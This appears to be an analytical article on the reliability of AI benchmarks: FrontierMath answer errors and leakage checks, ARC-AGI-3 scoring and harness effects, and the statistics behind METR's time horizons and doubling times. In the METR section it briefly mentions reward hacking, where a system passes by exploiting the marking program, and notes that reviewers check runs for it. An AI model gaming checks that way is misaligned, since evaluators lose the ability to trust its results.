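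The figure for the last period is also very uncertain. The rise of 1.5 in log-odds between Fable 5 and Astra has a standard error of about 1.1 if we treat the two results as independent. The fast progress in spring 2026 is more robust because it appears on every scale, but it coincides with the revision of the test.

### Faulty questions

The June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI had found more errors than it expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

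A problem with a wrong answer key lowers the highest possible score. If all 19 flawed problems in Tier 4 had wrong answer keys, a model could have earned credit on only about 30 of the 48 scored problems, so the old test's ceiling would have been about 63%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions would then be 60% of the possible score, instead of 38%. The three speeds in log-odds would become 0.36, 0.61 and 0.49 a month, and progress in the spring of 2026 would be less than twice as fast as in the period before, instead of three times as fast.

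That is an extreme case, and the real effect was smaller if systems could still get credit on some of the flawed problems. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on the revised test would show how large the effect was.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction, in January 2026, when Epoch fixed its grader for one problem and the wording of another. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which raised its score by 4.2 points. GPT-5 Pro gained credit for one, three months after its release. Charts from autumn 2025 and spring 2026 can therefore show different scores for the same model.

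### Leaked questions

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20, which allows a check for leakage. If OpenAI's models had trained on the 28 problems, they should do better on those than on the other 20.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. The difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the others. A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is only about 1.3 standard errors. With 53 held-out problems in those tiers, the comparison could reliably detect a leak only if it added about 15 points or more, so a smaller one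 remains possible.

### Attempts, budgets and lost connections

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. Counting every problem it solved at least once gives eight, which raises its score from 13% to 17%. A series that mixes single-run scores with scores combined this way would show a four-point improvement without any change in the model.

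量子位 reports that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem, but this is by the most generous count, which treats a problem as solved if any model has solved it in any run. That count was three when the test launched. It can only go up as testers run more systems, and it would rise for a while even if AI stopped improving.

In November 2025 Epoch also gave models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for each attempt, because more and more models were running out. It reran a selection of recent, strong models, while older models kept their scores from the smaller budget. Part of the later rise in scores may therefore come from the larger budget.

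Server errors can affect a model's score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems ran into errors on the provider's servers. Epoch generally marked such problems wrong, and Grok 4 scored 2%. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 problems also counted as failures because of server errors, after at least ten retries each.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the setup around the model

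The largest measured effect of test conditions comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of small puzzle games on a coloured grid (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading AI models scored 0.50%.

That score isn't the share of games solved. For each level that a system completes,

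level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, and levels that the system doesn't finish count as zero. A system that completed everything but needed twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. The Wilson interval and the log-odds therefore don't apply here in the way they do for a count of solved problems.

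The human baseline has also changed. It was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median player to 14 April, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient player should no longer set the standard. If the second-best player took 10 actions on a level, the median player 15 and an AI system 20, the switch would raise the system's score on that level from 25% to 56%.

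The software around the model affects the score even more. ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model itself saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long sessions.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
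|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 70.3% figure is ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

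ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the Provider Adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects a change of setup as well as a change of model. In the standard setup, the gain over those two months was 55 points, which is still very large. Between September and November, the standard score rose by another 7.6 points, while the Provider Adapter score could barely rise because it was already near 100%.

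Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for a different setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair.

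The two setups measure different things, so both sides have a point. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use, but a company can improve the features the adapter uses without improving its model, so a trend in these scores could mix the two kinds of progress. The standard setup holds the software fixed, but it understates the ability of models trained to work with their reasoning intact. An analyst can use either series as long as they use the same one throughout.

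Software written for particular games can have an even larger effect. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore excludes specially prepared systems from its official ranking.

The amount of reasoning the tester allows has a similar effect. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, its scores at the six effort settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The headline figure is the highest of these six scores, while the maximum effort setting gave 98.6%. Choosing the best of several runs biases a score upwards, for the same reason that selecting record-setters does.

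Because of the ceiling, the score also doesn't show how far a system outperforms the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. A successor that needed only a tenth as many actions as people could score almost no higher.

### The next test starts at the floor

Developers usually respond to a saturated test with a harder one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

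The Wilson interval for a score of 0 out of 68 runs from 0 to 5.3%, so the four systems could differ considerably in ability without the test showing it. METR has a similar problem at the top of its range, where it has too few long tasks to challenge the strongest systems. Epoch combines many tests into one index to bridge such gaps, but this requires tests on which the same systems score between the floor and the ceiling. A model somewhat better than Astra might solve 41 of 41 problems in Tier 4 and 3 of 68 in the new set, and those two results wouldn't show how much better it was.

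## METR's time horizon: estimating a single point

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how hard each test is. METR's time horizon instead measures both easy and hard tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR usually reports the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate is about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Reasonable changes to the method can lower the estimate to about five hours or raise it to more than 15.

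### Timing people, then running the AI

In early 2026 METR's test had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The tasks fall into 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks. A program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for two attempts is the square root of the product of their times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to slow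 attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically has about four human attempts. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

To test an AI system, METR gives a language model a scaffold and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs every task in the main set six times, although the data from early 2026 typically contain eight runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a system earns a pass by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

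### The success curve

METR next fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = σ( β (ln h − ln t) )

Here σ is the logistic curve, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. When a task's length equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

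Nguyen and Fithian formally define what the fit estimates. Their definition treats METR's 228 tasks as drawn from a pool of tasks. For each task length, the success curve gives the system's average chance of success over all tasks in the pool that take people that long. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. A different pool would have a different curve, so the same system can have many time horizons.

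A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It does this by maximising

Σ w × [ S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) ]

over all tasks, where S is the share of runs that the system passed and p is the chance that the curve predicts. The weight w is 1/√(number of tasks in the family). In a family of 16 similar tasks, each counts as a quarter of a task, so the whole family counts as four. Without these weights, a few large families could dominate the estimate, although Barry found in an analysis for METR that dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

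### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

METR also reports the length at which a system should succeed 80% of the time. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, so the logistic curve reaches it when its input is ln 4:

β (ln h − ln t) = ln 4

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and the published horizons imply a β of about 0.6. Dividing 12 hours by 4^(1/0.6), or 10.1, gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 should succeed 20% of the time on tasks 10.1 times as long as its 50% horizon, or about 121 hours, although no task in the test is longer than 30 hours.

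The fitted curve falls slowly:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

h and β determine the entire curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. If a system improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve may become flatter, which can *lower* the 80% horizon. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR says a more flexible curve would be better but that it has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

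### The bootstrap interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It randomly draws task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each task, in the same way. Then it recalculates the weights and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

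Redrawing whole families allows for the correlation between similar tasks, as clustered standard errors do.

The intervals are wide and lopsided. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end. Some redraws leave out most of the long tasks that the system failed, and the curve then crosses 50% at a much longer task length. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in the METR note that they had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

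As in other paired comparisons, testing two systems on the same tasks makes the estimate of the gap between them somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest. METR bootstraps each system separately, so the published intervals don't include this gain. Even so, according to the note, there is little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### A mistaken penalty

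The bootstrap assumes that the logistic curve and the human times are correct. Barry examined both assumptions in March 2026, mainly for Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. The analysis began with a mistake that METR had just corrected.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program multiplied the sum above by ten, subtracted β², and chose the curve that maximised the result, instead of the most likely curve. Subtracting β² penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization and often use it to stabilise a fit when data are scarce.

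Flattening a curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong system and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose the data show that a strong system passes 75% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 7.9 hours if β = 0.8 and at 9.6 hours if β = 0.7. For a weak system that passes 25% of two-hour tasks, the same change in slope lowers the horizon from 30 to 25 minutes. The penalty therefore tended to exaggerate the difference between strong and weak systems. Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

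### Failures on very short tasks

The larger problem with the logistic curve is that it reacts strongly to failures on the easiest tasks. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should take a person a few minutes or less. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of success on such a task and the system fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9, compared with only 0.7 for a failure at even odds. One such failure can therefore influence the curve as much as ten failures on tasks near the horizon.

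The fit can accommodate such failures with a flatter curve, which gives them a higher probability. The formula predicts one failure in about 400 attempts at a one-minute task if the horizon is nine hours and the slope is 0.95, but one in about 50 if the horizon is 12 hours and the slope is 0.6.

To measure the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only system whose 50% horizon fell substantially, because it had failed too few of the long tasks to constrain the curve.

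### Other curves through the same data

Barry then fitted about a dozen alternatives. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a small chance of failure. Another uses a Weibull curve, which treats the AI's failure on a task like a death in a study of survival times. A third gives every AI system the same slope and fits only h separately for each. Several use no formula for the curve. One of these takes a rolling average of the success rate on tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

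For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the common slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Barry tested which curves predict best by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the system's other results and comparing its predictions with the results left out. The curve with a common slope did best on both measures of error, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, a common slope also beat separate slopes on all but one of a dozen measures of accuracy, although a curve that bends did better still.

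That makes 8 hours 20 minutes at least as defensible as METR's 12 hours. But most of METR's tasks are much shorter than eight hours, so a curve's score in this kind of test depends mostly on those shorter tasks. Good predictions for them are only indirect evidence about where the curve crosses 50% for the strongest system.

### The choice of tasks

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, or about 15%. AI systems could have been trained on these, so Barry also estimated each horizon from the private tasks alone. For most systems, the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

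Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five optimisation problems from AI research, all of them public. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5:

| Public RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a language model to solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
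| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these particular ones. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, the 12-hour figure still depends heavily on one type of work at which Opus 4.6 is especially good.

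METR's own expansion of the test had similar effects. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from about 170 tasks to 228, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had rated before. Although the systems hadn't changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, so those intervals had given a fair idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. Barry considers this choice the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

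### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats every human time as exact. Barry estimated the error in these times by comparing several people's times for the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times that people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts reduces the factor of about three to about 1.6.

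These errors bias the horizon estimates. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, for the same reason that record scores tend to be lucky, so a system that passes them gets credit for harder work than it has done. The errors also blur the difference between short and long tasks, which flattens the curve and makes the 80% horizon too low.

As a simple check, Barry capped every task's length at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, which suggests that the high figures aren't due to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

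### The SIMEX correction

Barry's other approach was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but anyone can add more and watch what happens. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the error already in the data. Barry assumes that the logarithm of a human time has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n when n people have succeeded at the task, and 1.05 when the time is an expert's estimate.
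2. Multiply the task lengths by random factors that add λ times as much variance as the data already contain. Barry made 200 such datasets for each value of λ, leaving the very shortest tasks unchanged.
3. Fit the success curve to every dataset and describe how the horizon grows with the added noise, using the equation horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(kλ).
4. Extend that equation back to λ = −1. The total variance is (1 + λ) times the original, so at λ = −1 there would be no error left.

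For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45. Adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the horizon by e^0.45, or 1.57, on average. Removing the existing noise should divide the horizon by the same number, which would reduce it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 for four of the curves. Barry's percentage changes imply the uncorrected figures marked "about".

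| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with a common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

According to Barry, errors in task length could account for 25 to 40% of the Opus 4.6 estimate under the current logistic curve. Correcting for them also brings the estimates from the four curves much closer together. On the private tasks, all four are between five and six hours, around the lower end of the published interval.

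Barry warns readers not to rely on these numbers. SIMEX extends a trend into a region where there can be no data, and its result depends on the assumed size and form of the errors. When Barry doubled the noise in simulations, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. Reversing that effect could therefore lower the estimate by anywhere from zero to 60%. With one of the curves that use no formula, some noisy datasets produced a curve that never crossed 50%, so the method gave no estimate.

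### People who gave up

Another correction has the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Suppose we add this person's attempt to those of the two engineers who needed one and four hours. Counting it as six hours, the minimum possible, raises the geometric mean from two hours to 2 hours 53 minutes.

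ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. For instance, a contractor who stops because of other commitments provides less information about the task's length than one who has run out of ideas.

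ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. That figure covers errors that vary independently from task to task, which partly cancel out. An error in the same direction on every task, as large as the typical spread between people, would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR's choice of people could cause such shared errors. Its contractors are skilled but new to each project, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster. METR therefore thinks its human times are probably too long for experts doing similar work in their own jobs. If METR instead timed the best engineers at an AI company, the same AI results would give shorter horizons.

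### The top of the range

Long tasks limit the method most. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the test had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Most of the long tasks also lacked human timings, so the part of the curve that matters most for strong systems relied on the least accurate task lengths.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. If a system passed three of five unrelated tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%, so those five tasks alone couldn't show whether it succeeds more or less than half the time. The shorter tasks add information only through the assumed shape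 of the curve.

The whole interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. The upper ends, 55 and 66 hours, are about twice the length of the longest task in the test, so they depend on the assumption that success keeps declining along the same logistic curve. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

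METR replaced this test with a harder one, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, along with other evidence on how well AI systems can do AI research. TH2 adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old test, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

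Even the strongest systems fail some longer tasks, and without failures the fit can't locate the 50% point. But timing people on such tasks is expensive, since four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours of paid work. Estimating the times is cheaper but less reliable. If the estimates are no more accurate than the ones Barry examined, a task estimated at 40 hours has an 80% chance of actually taking between 10 and 160 hours. The new tasks therefore make the result depend less on extrapolating the curve and more on estimated human times.

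*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. If that means 40 hours and the interval is proportionally as wide as the one for Mythos Preview, the interval would run from about 21 to 138 hours.

METR also included work that depends on judgment. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Estimating a time horizon requires a rule for what counts as a pass, and that rule is much harder to write for a research idea than for a program that must run.

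Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra points out that most month-long software projects can also be split up, at least partly, so an AI that reliably completes 80-hour pieces might make progress on much larger projects if it can divide them well. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team needs, which would grow more slowly than one person's working time when a project is easy to divide.

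### What METR thinks the number means

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone. The AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. The even odds of success are an average across 12-hour tasks, so the system may always pass some and always fail others.

A time horizon is specific to the kind of work tested. METR's January note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Even within software, longer tasks are not always harder. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the success rate of OpenAI's model, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

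METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, little need for background knowledge and automatic checks. AI developers train their systems extensively on problems that a computer can mark, so the test may overstate how well they do on other work. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can replace someone for a working day.

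Many employers would need far more than a 50% success rate before handing a task to an AI system. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

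In its note, METR defends using time horizons to estimate the long-run rate of growth, which it gives more weight than "the exact time horizon of any particular model". The horizons span several powers of ten, from seconds for GPT-2 to hours for recent systems, so an error of a factor of two in one of them has little effect on that rate.

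## METR's trend: how firmly the doubling time is known

METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time has nearly halved. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year. AI systems did improve quickly between the two reports, but METR also changed its tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the start date of the fitted trend.

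### The estimate of March 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues rated about a dozen leading systems, from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), on 170 tasks. They fitted a least-squares line to the logarithm of each system's horizon against release date, and its slope gave a doubling time of 212 days. A bootstrap over task families, tasks and runs gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, or about 19% either way.

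Single horizons are much less certain than that, often with an uncertainty of a factor of two or more. The slope is more certain partly because six years at this rate make about ten doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the slope by only about a tenth. The errors in different systems' horizons are also highly correlated. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for AI, and a test with too many that are hard for AI lowers every system's horizon. This moves the whole line down without making it flatter.

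The doubling time for the 80% horizon was 213 days. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, as METR (2026) points out. If that curve has the same steepness for every system, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues also compared three shapes for the trend. A linear trend, with a fixed number of minutes gained each year, would have passed ten minutes by mid-2020, but GPT-3, released then, failed every task longer than a minute. A hyperbolic curve, which grows ever faster and reaches infinity on a particular date, also fitted badly. The exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96.

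That comparison ruled out two extreme shapes but not a gentle acceleration. A curve whose growth rate increases can always match the data at least as well as an exponential, because it has an extra parameter. With so few systems, the researchers thought such a curve would mostly fit noise in the data. They didn't fit an S-shaped curve either. METR explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

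### Shaking the data

To find out which errors mattered most, the researchers reran the analysis with random changes 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the AI systems, changed the weights and the regularization, and multiplied each human completion time by a random factor. Each time, they recorded when the trend would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of work.

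The choice of tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty. With all sources combined, the central estimate was late 2029, and the 80% range was about two years wide. That range covers only errors in measuring the past trend. The researchers were more worried about future changes in the trend and about how well their tasks represent real work.

Such dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the level of the trend line. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, those eight doublings take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

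The random factors for the human times were independent across tasks, so their effects on the trend line mostly cancelled out. The test did not include an error that grows steadily with task length, which would not cancel out.

The paper also contains an early sign that the starting date matters. The doubling time was 191 days when the analysis included only systems from GPT-4 onwards and excluded tasks that take people less than a minute, close to the 212 days for the whole period. Systems released in 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but the researchers considered a trend based on so few systems too fragile to extend into the future.

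### New tasks in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares doubling times on the original 170 tasks (TH1) with those on the enlarged set of 228 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The longest new series combines TH1 ratings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with TH1.1 ratings for later systems.

| Systems released since | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
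| 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| 2019 | TH1 before 2023, then TH1.1 | 196 days | – |
| 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – |
| 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – |

The fall from 212 days to 196 came mainly from systems released later in 2025, since both figures use the old tasks. The retest explains most of the fall from 165 to 131. METR lists both an old (TH1) and a new (TH1.1) rating for seven systems, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through their old ratings gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through their new ratings gives 138. The systems and dates are identical, so the retest alone shortened the doubling time by 21%. METR's published figures differ by the same percentage, so changes in the list of systems explain little of the difference.

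METR had also moved to new software for running the tests, but that explains little of the difference. When it ran three systems on the new tasks with both programs, the horizons barely differed. For OpenAI's o3 they were 116 and 119 minutes.

The same revision left the doubling time for the longest series at 196 days. The new tasks sharply lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions, but these lie near the middle of a series that starts in 2019, so lowering them hardly changes the slope of the line. They are the first points in a series that starts in 2023, where lowering them makes the line steeper.

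METR concludes that the tasks added in TH1.1 probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. If so, more testing on TH1 would not have produced the new figure of 131 days, because the two sets of tasks have different doubling times. The new figure is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the change is sampling noise, because the interval describes what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks and TH1.1 kept 155 of the old ones.

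### The starting date

The starting date affects the result even more than the change of tasks. Moving it from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either set of tasks. This could reflect a real speed-up in 2024, and Epoch AI finds a speed-up in three measures it chose, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. However, an analyst who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can make ordinary scatter look like a change of pace.

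Doubling times fitted to a single year are especially unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, whereas Kwa, West and colleagues had found 104 days for 2024 systems. One year contains only a few record-setting systems, and adding or dropping one at either end can greatly change the slope of the fitted line.

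*METR Time Horizons* treats the January revision as evidence that horizons were growing tenfold a year. TH1.1 implies yearly growth of about sevenfold for systems since 2023 and seventeenfold for systems since 2024. The article attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizable part of spending on computing power.

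### The estimate of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues combined TH1.1 with the longer tasks of TH2 and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is shorter than January's figure for systems since 2023 but longer than its figure for systems since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. METR could separate the effect of the new tasks with a comparison like the one with the seven systems, by fitting the same systems over the same dates with and without TH2.

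Combining two sets of tasks can also bias the doubling time, because the old tasks mainly determine the ratings of weak systems and the new ones those of strong systems. Suppose the human times in TH2 were twice as long as they should be, and this doubled the horizon of the newest systems only. In a series that appears to cover ten doublings in 36 months, one doubling would be false, and the remaining nine would give a doubling time of four months instead of 3.6.

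Press accounts can confuse these estimates. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's statement that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original estimate was seven months, and the estimate of about four months came later and covers systems since 2023.

### Moss's joint model

METR estimates each horizon separately and then draws a line through the results as if they were exact. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss instead fits the systems, the tasks and the trend together, using the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. The model is a form of item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends partly on its human time:

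difficulty = a + b × ln(human time) + the task's own deviation

The deviation allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty for AI. Each task also has its own slope, whereas METR's model has one slope per AI system. Ability is a function of release date, and when that function is linear, the horizon grows exponentially.

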